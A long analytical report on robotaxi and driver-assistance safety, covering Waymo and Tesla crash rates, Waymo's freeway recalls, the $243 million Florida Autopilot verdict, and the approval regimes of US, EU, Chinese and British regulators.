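The American rate has stayed between about 1.1 and 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles since 2014, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). To show that its rate is no higher than 1.2, a driverless fleet would need to drive 250 million miles (3 ÷ 0.000000012) without a death. One death would raise the requirement to about 395 million miles.

Waymo has now driven more than 250 million miles, but it doesn't publish deaths separately because it considers its mileage too low to compare them. The IIHS study allows a rough comparison. Human drivers in its four cities were involved in 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. (This is higher than the national death rate partly because a fatal crash between two cars counts once for each car.) At that rate, they would have been in 1.1 fatal crashes over the 50 million miles Waymo drove in the study. Waymo was in none, but average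 drivers would also have been in none about one time in three.

Over 271 million miles, average drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes. Waymo's percentages imply that its cars had only three crashes that caused serious injury or death, so at most three were fatal, assuming that Waymo obtained all the police reports. Average drivers would do that well about 15% of the time, so the evidence on deaths alone is encouraging but still weak.

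Serious injuries are more informative, because Waymo had about three crashes that caused them, compared with the 58 expected from its benchmark. A fleet that avoids so many serious crashes probably prevents deaths too, unless it is prone to a rare and unusually deadly kind of failure that hasn't happened yet. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts raised this limit of the data, and no crash rate can rule out such a failure.

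### Tesla's fourteen crashes

Tesla's robotaxis have a much shorter record. They had 14 reported crashes in about their first eight months in Austin, with safety monitors on board (Bloomberg Law, *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months*, 2026). *By Tesla's own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse* (Gioino, 2026) divides an estimated 800,000 miles by 14 to get one crash every 57,000 miles. Tesla's own figure for the average American is one minor collision every 229,000 miles, four times as far. Against another benchmark of one crash every 500,000 miles, the robotaxis did eight times worse.

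Neither comparison is sound. Tesla's figure of 229,000 miles is a guess and leaves out gentle contacts, but the 14 crashes it is compared with include a Tesla backing into a pole or tree at 1 mph and a collision between a bus and a stationary Tesla. The benchmark of 500,000 miles seems to come from counting crashes instead of the vehicles involved in them, which makes people look 1.8 times safer than they are.

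A better comparison would be between Tesla's more serious crashes and those of drivers in Austin, who have 3.48 police-reported crashes per million miles. The result depends almost entirely on how many of Tesla's 14 crashes an ordinary driver would have reported.

| Tesla crashes counted | Per million miles | Compared with Austin drivers |
|---|---|---|
| 3, the share IIHS counted for other firms | 3.8 | About the same |
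| 7, or half | 8.8 | 2.5 times as many |
| All 14 | 17.5 | 5 times as many |

Three is probably too low, because by the time Tesla's service began, firms no longer had to report the most trivial contacts. Some of the slow crashes also mattered. In July 2025 a Tesla turning right hit an SUV at 2 mph. Tesla first reported only property damage, then changed its report to say that someone had gone to hospital. The mileage is also uncertain. Gioino's estimate includes only paid miles, so the true rate per mile may be lower. But the monitors must have prevented some crashes that a driverless car would have had. The early record gives some reason for concern, but it is too uncertain to provide a reliable multiple.

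Tesla's later filings look better. Electrek reported in June 2026 that Tesla's crash total had reached 18 and that the company had finally published its crash descriptions. In most cases the automated system was not at fault, and many were the rear-end and sideswipe collisions that Waymo also reports. Four more reports followed in July, one of which involved a remote operator, according to Walford (2026) in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*.

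That month Tesla's AI chief told investors that the company's unsupervised cars had driven more than 380,000 miles with "zero notable incidents", as Compton (2026) reported in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*. This proves little, because by the rule of three the true rate could still be 7.9 incidents per million miles, more than twice the rate of police-reported crashes among Austin's drivers. They would also drive 380,000 miles without an injury crash more than half the time.

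By November, after two months of service, the Cybercab had eight reported crashes, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). That number means little without the Cybercab's mileage, since eight crashes would be alarming over half a million miles but good over five million. The count also depends on what qualifies as a crash. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* describes a September report from Dallas about a car that drove over a pothole at 29 mph. One of its two riders said they had sought medical care.

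Tesla now has enough miles for a much better test. Drivers with Austin's crash rate would have about 35 police-reported crashes in ten million miles. If Tesla's cars had half as many, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance. For this test, Tesla would need to publish its driverless miles by city and month, as Waymo does by city, and someone would have to sort its crashes the way IIHS sorted Waymo's.

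Crash counts leave out dangerous driving that doesn't cause a crash. On 9 October 2026, NHTSA began to evaluate a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. The petition covers about 1,000 Model Ys and Cybercabs. The evidence so far consists of one complaint and three videos from social media, with no crashes. NHTSA is still considering whether to investigate and has made no finding against Tesla.

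### School buses and closed lanes

Waymo's crash rate also leaves out traffic violations that don't cause a crash. Its cars have repeatedly passed stopped school buses, which is illegal because children may be crossing. Waymo updated its software in late 2025 to correct this, but most of the violations happened afterwards, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering nearly 3,000 cars into whether the update had failed.

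A Waymo car hit a nine-year-old near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, causing minor injuries. Waymo said the car had braked sooner than a person probably would have. NHTSA and the NTSB are investigating.

Crash rates also leave out the harm a robotaxi can do by standing still. If it blocks a fire engine or an ambulance, someone may die waiting for help without any collision. During the San Francisco power cut, Waymo's cars spent minutes standing at dark junctions, which would not count as a safety problem in a crash rate.

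The failures on freeways had the largest consequences.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 May | Waymo cars enter freeway construction zones in California, which leads to a first restriction |
| June | Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 cars because some had driven past ramp-closure signs |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more cases of cars in closed freeway lanes |
| 9 November | Three cars enter a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame |
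| 10 November | A car tries to overtake police who are slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and drives on to the shoulder |
| 11 November | California's DMV bars Waymo's driverless cars from freeways |
| 17 November | The order becomes public. Waymo has stopped freeway rides nationwide |
| 19 November | Waymo files two recalls, each covering all 4,488 cars |

*Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) describes the June recall, and Rivers reports the later incidents from Waymo's recall documents. *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (Technopolis News, 2026) reports that the DMV called the driverless freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering construction zones after Waymo had taken steps to prevent it. The nationwide pause affected the five areas where Waymo offered freeway rides: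 San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

One of the November recalls concerns officers who direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed an officer's signal, but something then blocked its view of the officer. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November, before it filed the recall. The other concerns closed freeway lanes, and Waymo is keeping its cars off freeways while it works on the fix.

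Waymo says the 11 closed-lane incidents in October and November caused no collisions or injuries. People also drive into roadworks, and without a comparable human rate it's hard to say whether Waymo's cars do so more often. But 11 incidents in 40 days is a lot when workers may be in the lane. If a car hit a worker in one incident out of 50, that would happen about every six months at this pace. Waymo's cars all run much the same software, so a fault in one is likely to recur across the fleet until the company corrects it. The restriction in California will remain until Waymo shows that it has corrected the fault.

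## Who is responsible for a crash, and what buyers were told

A person injured in a crash caused by a driverless taxi can usually hold the company that runs it responsible. If a driver was supervising the automated system, the driver and the carmaker can each blame the other.

Carmakers argue that if they warned a driver and the driver agreed to supervise the car, the driver is responsible for a crash. In a court filing, Tesla (2025) stated that manufacturers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers". People ran stop signs while looking for their phones long before driver assistance existed. If courts make firms pay whenever someone misuses a safety feature, firms may leave it out.

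Critics reply that a maker can encourage the misuse. It may advertise the car as almost able to drive itself, let owners turn the system on where it wasn't designed to work, and do little to check that they are watching the road. Brett Schreiber, a lawyer for two people hit in Florida, blamed Tesla's "misrepresentations" of what Autopilot could do, according to Jalopnik's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Judgement Over Fatal 2019 Autopilot Crash*. His clients were standing beside a parked car and had not agreed to supervise the system.

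### How responsibility moves between levels

SAE's levels are engineering definitions, and liability law varies between countries and between American states. But lawyers use the levels as evidence of what each party should have been doing, so blame tends to fall on whichever party was supposed to be watching the road.

At Level 2, that job belongs to the driver throughout. An injured person can still sue the maker, but has to show that a defect in the car or inadequate warnings contributed to the crash. In many states, a jury can then divide the fault.

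At Level 3, liability depends largely on whether the car has asked the driver to take over and given them time to respond. If it crashes before then, the maker is the obvious party to pay. A driver who ignores the request takes on much of the blame. Mercedes-Benz reportedly accepted liability for Drive Pilot, which made this division clearer to buyers.

At Level 4, the people on board do not drive, so there is little to blame them for in a crash. Responsibility is fairly simple to assign in Waymo's case because the company both develops the system and runs the service. The owner of a private driverless car might still be at fault, for example for ignoring a necessary repair. Responsibility is harder to assign for test cars with safety monitors. After an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018, prosecutors decided not to charge the company, but the monitor pleaded guilty to endangerment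 in 2023.

If Tesla lets customers' cars drive unsupervised in some areas, as it plans to, the same car could be at Level 4 on one street and Level 2 on the next. Responsibility for a crash might then depend on which level the car was operating at a few seconds earlier, and Tesla's own data would often be the best evidence of that.

### The crash on Card Sound Road

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot a few miles from his home in Key Largo, Florida. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph on that road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62 mph while the system kept steering. He then dropped his phone and bent down to find it.

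The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck the couple standing next to it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was badly injured.

Much of the evidence favoured Tesla. McGee had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, which gave him about 11 seconds at his speed. He accepted that it was his job to respond to stop signs. About a minute before the crash, the car had displayed a message that the cruise control would not brake while he was overriding it. Tesla also tested advanced cars from 2019 and found that none would have avoided a crash at McGee's speed.

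But the car had detected the stop sign, the end of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, and it did not sound an alarm or brake. Tesla said in its manual that automatic steering was only for highways and limited-access roads, yet the software allowed it on this two-lane county road. In three months of ownership, McGee had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattention. After a strikeout, he often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and switched Autopilot on again. By the time of the crash, he had received one strikeout on that trip and was one chime away from another.

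McGee's case suggests that a driver can understand that they must supervise the car and still rely on it. He testified that he knew Autopilot did not make the car self-driving, but he also believed that it would stop for a parked car. Judge Beth Bloom compared him to a ship's captain who is responsible for the voyage but thinks the first mate can handle most of it.

### A third of the fault

The plaintiffs alleged three design defects: Autopilot worked on roads it wasn't designed for, it had no camera to check the driver's attention, and the car did not brake automatically for obstacles outside its lane. They also argued that Tesla's warnings were inadequate.

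Bloom let these claims go to a jury but dismissed a separate claim that Tesla had negligently misrepresented the car. Under Florida law, the injured person must have relied on the false statement, and there was no evidence that Benavides Leon or Angulo had. The jury still heard some of Elon Musk's statements about Autopilot, and Tesla argues that the statements prejudiced the trial.

The car's on-screen messages told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel but did not mention injury or death, so Bloom considered them closer to instructions than warnings. The manual did mention death, but McGee had not read it, and the plaintiffs' expert said it was hard to find on the touchscreen. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) objects that nobody needs a warning about speeding through a stop sign while looking for a phone. That's true, but it is much less obvious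 that a car can detect a parked vehicle and still drive into it.

In August 2025, the jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was $42.6 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. McGee had settled with the plaintiffs separately, and Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement, according to Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025).

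Tesla argues that the plaintiffs never identified a car from 2019 with all three of the missing features. But GM's Super Cruise, launched in 2017, already had two of them. It worked only on mapped highways and used a camera to check the driver. The third complaint, about automatic braking, was weaker because a car that brakes for objects outside its lane will also brake for some that pose no danger, and because one of the plaintiffs' own experts never firmly concluded that the braking should have activated.

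It is also hard to prove that Autopilot caused McGee's behaviour. Mary Cummings, another expert for the plaintiffs, conceded that he might have picked up his phone even without Autopilot. But she thought the stricter rules in Tesla's December 2023 recall would probably have prevented the crash, because McGee would have been suspended from Autopilot that day. His record of 23 strikeouts makes that plausible, and makes it seem reasonable to assign Tesla a minority share of the fault.

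The Chamber calls such verdicts an "innovation tax". The plaintiffs claimed only that a car with Autopilot needs these safeguards, not that every car does, so Tesla would have risked less by offering no driver assistance. This is the makers' best argument, and it would be very strong if Autopilot clearly saved lives, but the independent studies of partial automation have not found a benefit beyond that of automatic braking. Super Cruise also shows that a maker can sell the assistance with the safeguards.

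### The $200 million punishment

Punitive damages punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim. Florida allows them against a carmaker only if clear and convincing evidence shows a reckless disregard for human life "equivalent to manslaughter". Bloom let the jury consider them because the NTSB, after the fatal Autopilot crash of 2016, had recommended restricting such systems to the conditions they were designed for. The plaintiffs had evidence that Tesla could have done this and chose not to.

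Tesla's supporters rely on *Tesla v. Banner*, in which a Florida appeals court refused in February 2025 to allow punitive damages over another fatal Autopilot crash. The court described Autopilot as "state-of-the-art" and found that it met industry standards. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business legal group, argues that punitive damages should have been ruled out in the Key Largo case too, because Autopilot met those standards, Tesla had tried to reduce misuse, and the driver bore a larger share of the fault. Bloom replied that the Banner court had ruled at an earlier stage, with less evidence of what Tesla knew.

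Tesla also disputes how Bloom applied Florida's usual limit on punitive damages, which is three times the compensation. Bloom started from the full $129 million, which would allow up to $387 million. Tesla wants to start from its own $42.6 million share. The Chamber points out that under Bloom's method, a firm with 1% of the fault for a $1 million injury would owe $10,000 in compensation but could face $3 million in punitive damages. Tesla also argues that the US Constitution bars punitive damages in this case from exceeding the compensation.

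| If the appeals court | Compensation from Tesla | Punitive damages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upholds the whole verdict | $42.6 million | $200 million | $242.6 million |
| Limits the punishment to three times Tesla's share | $42.6 million | $127.7 million | $170.3 million |
| Limits the punishment to Tesla's share | $42.6 million | $42.6 million | $85.1 million |
| Removes the punishment | $42.6 million | None | $42.6 million |
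| Finds Tesla not liable | None | None | None |

The court could also order a new trial or reduce the compensation. The jury awarded Angulo $70 million before the division of fault, more than the $54 million his lawyers had requested.

Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supported" it, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the federal Eleventh Circuit, which does not appear to have ruled yet. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting Tesla in July, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. A bill to limit the liability of firms that make driver-assistance systems died in Florida's senate in March, though its sponsor can file it again.

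### Earlier wins and the crash in Katy

Tesla had won its earlier Autopilot trials. In April 2023, a Los Angeles jury cleared it in the case of a driver who said Autopilot had steered her into a kerb. That October, it won the first trial over a death involving Autopilot. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that the driver in that case had been drinking. In 2024, shortly before trial, Tesla settled with the family of Walter Huang, who had died in a crash in Mountain View.

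The Florida victims were bystanders, which probably made a difference. A carmaker has a fairly good defense against a driver who ignored a warning on the screen, but the warning did not protect a bystander like Benavides Leon.

Martha Avila, the 76-year-old killed when a Tesla crashed into her home in Katy, Texas, on 19 June 2026, was also a bystander, but the evidence against Tesla looks much weaker in her case. The driver told police that he had passed out while using Autopilot. NTSB's preliminary report, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), found that he had switched on FSD (Supervised) and then overridden it by pressing the accelerator to 100%. The car was travelling at more than 70 mph on a street with a 30 mph limit. His phone contained a search for "Tesla FSD not aggressive enough", according to The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home*.

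McGee had also pressed the accelerator, but by no more than 20%, and his car kept steering itself, so he had some reason to think Autopilot was still helping. A driver who floors the pedal on a residential street has taken full control of the car's speed, and it is hard to see how a misleading name or a missing camera would explain the crash.

The finding does not settle the case, because car data record how far the pedal moved but not why, and the NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. Prosecutors charged the driver with manslaughter on 1 July, and Avila's family has sued both him and Tesla, according to ABC13 Houston's *Tesla driver manually overrode FSD, reached speeds of more than 70 mph* (2026). The family's lawyers could still argue that the car should have refused to accelerate towards a house.

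The local news site Covering Katy reported that Tesla released its account of the Katy crash four days afterward. The NTSB's data later supported that account. In the Florida case, Tesla told the plaintiffs that certain crash data did not exist, but an independent researcher then recovered the data. Bloom penalised Tesla in October 2025 for violations she called "willful" and "deliberate". If the maker's records are used to determine who was driving, victims and investigators need access to them whether or not they help the maker.

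### California's case against two names

In 2022, California's DMV accused Tesla of misleading buyers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". Tesla added "(Supervised)" to the second name in 2024. The Associated Press noted that experts and regulators had called the original name misleading.

In December 2025, the DMV adopted an administrative judge's ruling that the marketing was deceptive. The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state for 30 days, but the DMV gave the company time to correct its marketing first. Tesla stopped using the name "Autopilot" to sell cars in California, and in February 2026 the DMV confirmed that it would not suspend sales.

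The remedy changed what Tesla tells new buyers, but people who bought the software earlier and want their money back have to sue. Some have joined class actions accusing Tesla of false promises about its cars' ability to drive themselves. In 2026, according to Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class*, Tesla asked the federal Ninth Circuit to break up these classes, arguing that there is no proof every member saw the disputed statement on its website. If Tesla succeeds, many buyers' claims may be too small to pursue alone.

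Buyers in these cases have one advantage over crash victims. They need to show that they paid for something they did not get, and Musk has admitted that cars with the HW3 computer can't drive unsupervised. A crash victim who blames the advertising has to show that it changed how somebody drove.

### What a name does to a driver

There is fairly good evidence that a system's name affects what drivers think is safe. In 2019, IIHS asked more than 2,000 drivers what would be safe to do while using five Level 2 systems, giving them only the systems' names. For "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with at most 33% for any other name.

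In 2020, the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety described the same system to two groups of volunteers. It called the system "AutonoDrive" for the first group and emphasised what it could do, and called it "DriveAssist" for the second and emphasised its limits. In the first group, 42% thought the name made the system sound more capable than it was, compared with 11% in the second. Because the briefings also differed in emphasis, the gap can't be attributed to the name alone.

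Tesla commissioned its own survey in Germany, in which 47 of 675 drivers, or 7%, thought that a car with Autopilot could drive itself. At that rate, 70,000 of a million owners would think so. The survey provides little evidence about whether the name "Autopilot" misled drivers, because Tesla did not also ask similar drivers about the same car under another name.

The evidence linking belief to behaviour is much weaker. Cummings admitted in the Florida case that she had no study showing that the word "Autopilot" confused users. There was no evidence that McGee had seen Tesla's video claiming that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons", and he did not think Musk's statements had influenced his purchase. But he said he had probably watched videos of people driving Teslas without their hands on the wheel. Such demonstrations may well influence drivers more than a name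 does.

Experience with the car probably matters more than the system's name. In the later IIHS survey of owners, Super Cruise users were the most comfortable treating their car as self-driving and ProPILOT Assist users were the least. The names suggest the opposite. Accurate names are worth requiring because they cost almost nothing and may help new buyers, but there is little reason to expect them to prevent many crashes on their own.

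Most Americans are wary of automated cars. In a survey that the motoring organisation AAA published in early 2025, 13% of US drivers said they would trust a self-driving car, up from 9% a year before, and about six in ten said they were afraid of one. This wariness does little to make supervision safer, because most of the people supervising these cars liked the technology enough to buy it.

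## Approval before sale or investigation after failure

Lawsuits start after somebody gets hurt. Regulators can act earlier, but the United States and the European Union differ on how early. Under the American system of self-certification, a carmaker declares that its vehicle meets federal standards, sells it, and answers to NHTSA if something seems wrong. The European Union uses type approval, which requires an authority to approve a vehicle or system before it can be sold.

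The best argument for the American practice is that waiting can lead to more deaths. Arizona let Waymo take the drivers out of its cars in 2017 without first approving the software. By Waymo's own figures, its driverless cars have had about three crashes with a serious injury or a death, where average drivers would have had 58. If a regulator had kept the cars off the road until it was certain they were safe, those figures imply there would have been about 55 more such crashes. The regulator would also have struggled to become certain, because rare failures show up only over many millions of miles.

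The best argument for requiring approval before sale is that the pedestrian in front of a faulty car never agreed to help test it, and every car that runs the software has the same fault. A maker is also much more willing to change a product it can't yet sell. Which argument is better in a given case depends on whether the product turns out to be safe, which nobody knows when sales begin.

### Certifying a car with no steering wheel

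On 3 September 2026, the day Tesla put its first Cybercabs into service in Austin, NHTSA opened an audit of how the company had certified them. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) covers an estimated 1,000 cars, which have no conventional steering wheel, pedals or mirrors.

Federal standards set requirements for parts such as brakes, lights and airbags, and the people who wrote most of them assumed a human driver. One standard requires mirrors that show the driver what is behind. Tesla told NHTSA that the Cybercab complies with all applicable standards, and NHTSA wants to know how far that claim depends on Tesla deciding that some standards don't apply. A maker can reasonably argue that a car nobody drives doesn't need a driver's mirror, but it's less reasonable for the maker alone to decide which rules it can ignore.

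Tesla could have requested an exemption instead. An exemption lets a manufacturer sell up to 2,500 vehicles a year that don't meet a standard, which is a low limit for a car that Tesla wants to mass-produce. In 2022, Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox, also certified a vehicle without a steering wheel. NHTSA investigated until August 2025, then gave Zoox an exemption for demonstration rides, and Zoox withdrew its claim that the vehicles met the standards. A finding against Tesla might therefore limit the number of Cybercabs without taking them off the road.

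Tesla's certification that the Cybercab meets every federal safety standard would show little about how the car drives, because no federal standard tests whether software recognises a red light or a person at a crossing. NHTSA relies instead on its power to order a recall when it finds an unreasonable risk.

### Permits in California and Texas

States decide who may drive on their roads, and some use that power to fill part of the gap. California's DMV issues separate permits for testing with a safety monitor, testing without one, and offering driverless cars to the public. A firm also needs permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission to carry passengers.

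Texas used to treat driverless cars much like any others, but a 2025 law requires commercial operators to get the state's authorisation. Operators declare that their cars can obey traffic laws, record data and stop safely if the system fails, and they give the emergency services a plan for dealing with the cars. The state can suspend an authorisation, but it still relies on self-certification and doesn't test the cars first.

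The lighter rules probably brought Tesla's service to the public sooner, since its driverless cars carry passengers in Texas and Florida but not in California. But California's permits have let the state's regulators act quickly. The DMV suspended Cruise 22 days after the dragging in San Francisco, and it barred Waymo from freeways two days after three cars drove into a construction closure. NHTSA, by comparison, has been investigating since October 2024 how FSD performs in glare and fog.

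California had approved both services beforehand, so its checks missed both faults. The permits were useful mainly because the state could withdraw them.

### Eighteen months of Dutch tests

European countries apply UN Regulation 171 to Level 2 systems, which the regulation calls driver control assistance systems. FSD (Supervised) does not fully comply with it because the car can start manoeuvres such as lane changes by itself, on city streets and country roads, while the driver's hands are off the wheel. Tesla therefore needed an exemption under Article 39 of the EU's vehicle-approval law, which covers new technology that doesn't fit the existing rules. Jakobi explains in *Tesla Assisted Driving* that a system exempted this way must offer an equivalent level of safety, and that this one runs on Tesla's newer AI4 computer.

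Tesla applied to RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, which approved the system for use in the Netherlands on 10 April 2026 after what it describes as more than 18 months of testing. The car checks that the driver's eyes are on the road and that their hands are free to take the wheel. It warns an inattentive driver and eventually locks them out of the system for a time. RDW argued that this strict monitoring makes the system "safer than other driver assistance systems".

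RDW soon had to defend its evidence. Reuters' *Exclusive-Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators* (2026) reported that Tesla had sent RDW a link to its American safety report in November 2024. Soon after the Dutch approval, Tesla also sent Swedish officials a presentation with its claim of a sevenfold advantage over the average American driver. RDW replied that it does not rely on "marketing claims or external statistics". According to Sterling's *Dutch transportation minister defends Tesla FSD approval*, the minister, Vincent Karremans, also denied that the approval was based on Tesla's statistics.

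RDW's later *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes more than 1,000 test runs over 3,000 hours, on test tracks and public roads, in busy cities and in extreme weather. RDW also used data from 1.8 million kilometres of driving with FSD in Europe, and compared the test cars with recent Teslas that met European safety rules but did not have the system. Its own data experts reviewed Tesla's analysis. RDW had earlier called the system safer than others, but here it called it "at least as safe".

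Comparing new Teslas with other new Teslas is far better than comparing them with the average American car. But 1.8 million kilometres is only about 1.1 million miles, and people driving Teslas manually in North America have a major collision about every two million miles. At that rate, manual drivers would more likely than not have covered the same distance without a major collision, so RDW can't have learned much about serious crashes from it.

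Tests are better at finding frequent faults than rare ones. Testing a manoeuvre 300 times would have a 95% chance of revealing a fault that occurs once in 100 attempts, but only a 3% chance of revealing one that occurs once in 10,000. Even the rarer fault would matter in a fleet of thousands of cars.

RDW made Tesla report monthly instead of yearly, and it says that nearly 40,000 cars have driven about 24 million kilometres (15 million miles) in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents". At North American rates, Teslas would have had seven or eight major collisions over that distance when driven by hand and about three on FSD. No major collisions would be encouraging, but RDW doesn't define a relevant incident, and it may have left out crashes that it blamed on the driver or on somebody else.

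### "Trust us on this"

RDW has described how much it tested but has not published detailed results. Its general manager, Bernd van Nieuwenhoven, said, "Trust us on this, we tested it extensively", according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Tesla faces EU skepticism over automated-driving tech, records show* (2026).

In April 2025 Tesla asked RDW to confirm that it would never publish documents about FSD, 苏 reports. RDW says it is withholding them to protect trade secrets, not because Tesla asked. Kirkham and Mannes (2026) report in *Pressured by Tesla, European Regulators Keep 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data Secret* that six other European regulators, including those of Germany and Denmark, also refuse to release test data.

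There is good reason to keep the software's design secret but little reason to withhold the results, because a rival couldn't copy Tesla's driver monitor from knowing how often it missed a phone. Publishing the results might also help RDW, which can't otherwise show that pressure from Tesla made no difference. According to emails described in *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show* (Lambert, 2026), Tesla pressed RDW to scale back its review and balked at a bill of €365,000. A carmaker can apply to whichever national authority it likes, so an authority has some reason to keep applicants happy.

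The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group in Brussels, sent RDW nine questions and reproduced them in *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* (2026). ETSC asked how the monitor responds to a driver holding a phone, whether RDW had tested the system at night, and whether RDW knew of NHTSA's investigations into red lights and glare. It also asked how RDW had assessed the risk that drivers come to rely too much on the car after months of use. RDW's later explanation covers its data sources and monthly reporting but gives no figures on phones or on attention over time.

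The most serious gap is in the evidence on driver attention. Drivers in the American studies of Autopilot changed their habits within weeks, and a regulator's professional testers can't show how a commuter will behave in the sixth month of use.

ETSC also objects to hands-off driving in cities, where pedestrians are more common than on motorways. A driver whose hands are off the wheel has to put them back before steering, and at 50 km/h the car travels 14 metres for each second of delay. But force on the wheel is a poor measure of attention, so a camera that reliably tracks the eyes may do more for safety than a hands-on rule. No one can judge whether Tesla's camera does unless RDW publishes its test results.

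### Fifty per cent over the limit

The European version of FSD originally let drivers set a "speed offset" of up to 50%, so the car could drive at 75 km/h in a 50 km/h zone. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so the car would need 2.25 times the distance to brake from 75 km/h as from 50 km/h. Claims Journal (2026) reported that the Swedish Transport Administration recommended voting against the system unless Tesla removed this ability. ETSC (2026) argued that the offset breaches both UN and EU rules.

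Officials in Estonia and Denmark, which had already allowed FSD, answered that the driver remains responsible for the speed. That is legally clear but not very reassuring, because once a driver sets a speed offset, the car speeds on street after street, whereas in an ordinary car the driver has to keep pressing the accelerator.

Tesla has since cut the maximum to 10% above the speed limit, and the setting returns to zero each time the car starts. At 55 km/h in a 50 km/h zone, the braking distance is 21% longer than at the limit. According to Jakobi, drivers must also hold the wheel at speeds above 130 km/h, and the car warns inattentive drivers earlier than before.

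RDW had approved the system with the 50% offset. Pressure from France, Germany and other countries got the offset reduced, which is a point in favour of giving 27 governments a say. A Finnish official, Jukka Juhola, also asked whether Tesla really meant to allow hands-free driving on icy roads at 80 km/h. Denmark's motoring association found a serious error in the car's behaviour, according to ETSC (2026). These doubts were not simply hostility to the technology, since a Danish regulator thought the cars "did perform very well" in Copenhagen's rush hour.

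### The vote on 15 December

While the EU was deliberating, individual countries could recognise the Dutch approval without repeating the tests, according to The Next Web's *Slovenia becomes the sixth EU country to clear Tesla’s FSD*. Lithuania did so in May, followed by Belgium and Denmark in June. By 2 December, Jakobi counted twelve countries, including Italy, the most recent, but not Germany.

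EU-wide approval needs votes from at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Small countries alone could meet the first requirement but not the second. France has about 15% of the EU's people and Germany about 19%. Together with Sweden and Finland, which also raised concerns, they have roughly 37%, enough to block the approval.

Observers had expected a vote on 6 October, but the committee meeting is now due on 15 December. Reuters' *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026) reported the postponement in November. The Netherlands submitted a revised list of changes on 10 November, and RDW has approved the new name, Tesla Assisted Driving. Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026) reported that the French transport minister, Philippe Tabarot, announced on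 4 December that France would vote in favour. France also asked Tesla to monitor the system more closely on French roads. French support makes approval considerably more likely but does not guarantee it.

If the committee rejects the system, the Dutch approval and the national recognitions based on it will lapse after six months. If it approves, Tesla can offer the system throughout the EU, and Article 40 of the same law requires the Commission to propose matching changes to the UN rules. ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* objects that a committee meeting in private would be setting policy for hands-off city driving in general. Britain and Japan had wanted to pause work on the UN rules until there was more experience with the systems already allowed.

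### China after the Xiaomi crash

China tightened its rules after a crash that killed three students. On 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 was travelling at 116 km/h with driver assistance on when it reached a lane closed for roadworks on a motorway in Anhui province. By Xiaomi's account, the car gave a warning and began to slow, and the driver took over about a second later. The car hit a concrete barrier at about 97 km/h, two to four seconds after the warning.

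Within three weeks, China's industry ministry told carmakers to stop advertising driver assistance as "autonomous" or "smart" driving and to stop testing unfinished features on customers. It also tightened its control of software updates. That September, the ministry published a draft mandatory safety standard for Level 2 systems, and Xiaomi recalled nearly 117,000 SU7s to improve how their software handled unusual situations.

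Tesla improves its software by releasing new versions often. Reviewing each version before release could catch a dangerous one, but it would also delay repairs. If a fault caused one injury a week across a fleet, an eight-week review of the repair would mean eight more injuries. A regulator can reduce this harm by allowing urgent repairs immediately and reviewing new features before release.

Tesla began sending its assisted-driving software to some Chinese cars on 4 December 2026, after long regulatory delays.

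### Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 covers self-driving cars, not Level 2 systems. The government must authorise a car before anyone can use it as self-driving. The safety principles behind that decision must be designed to make these cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". That standard is higher than average human driving and harder to measure.

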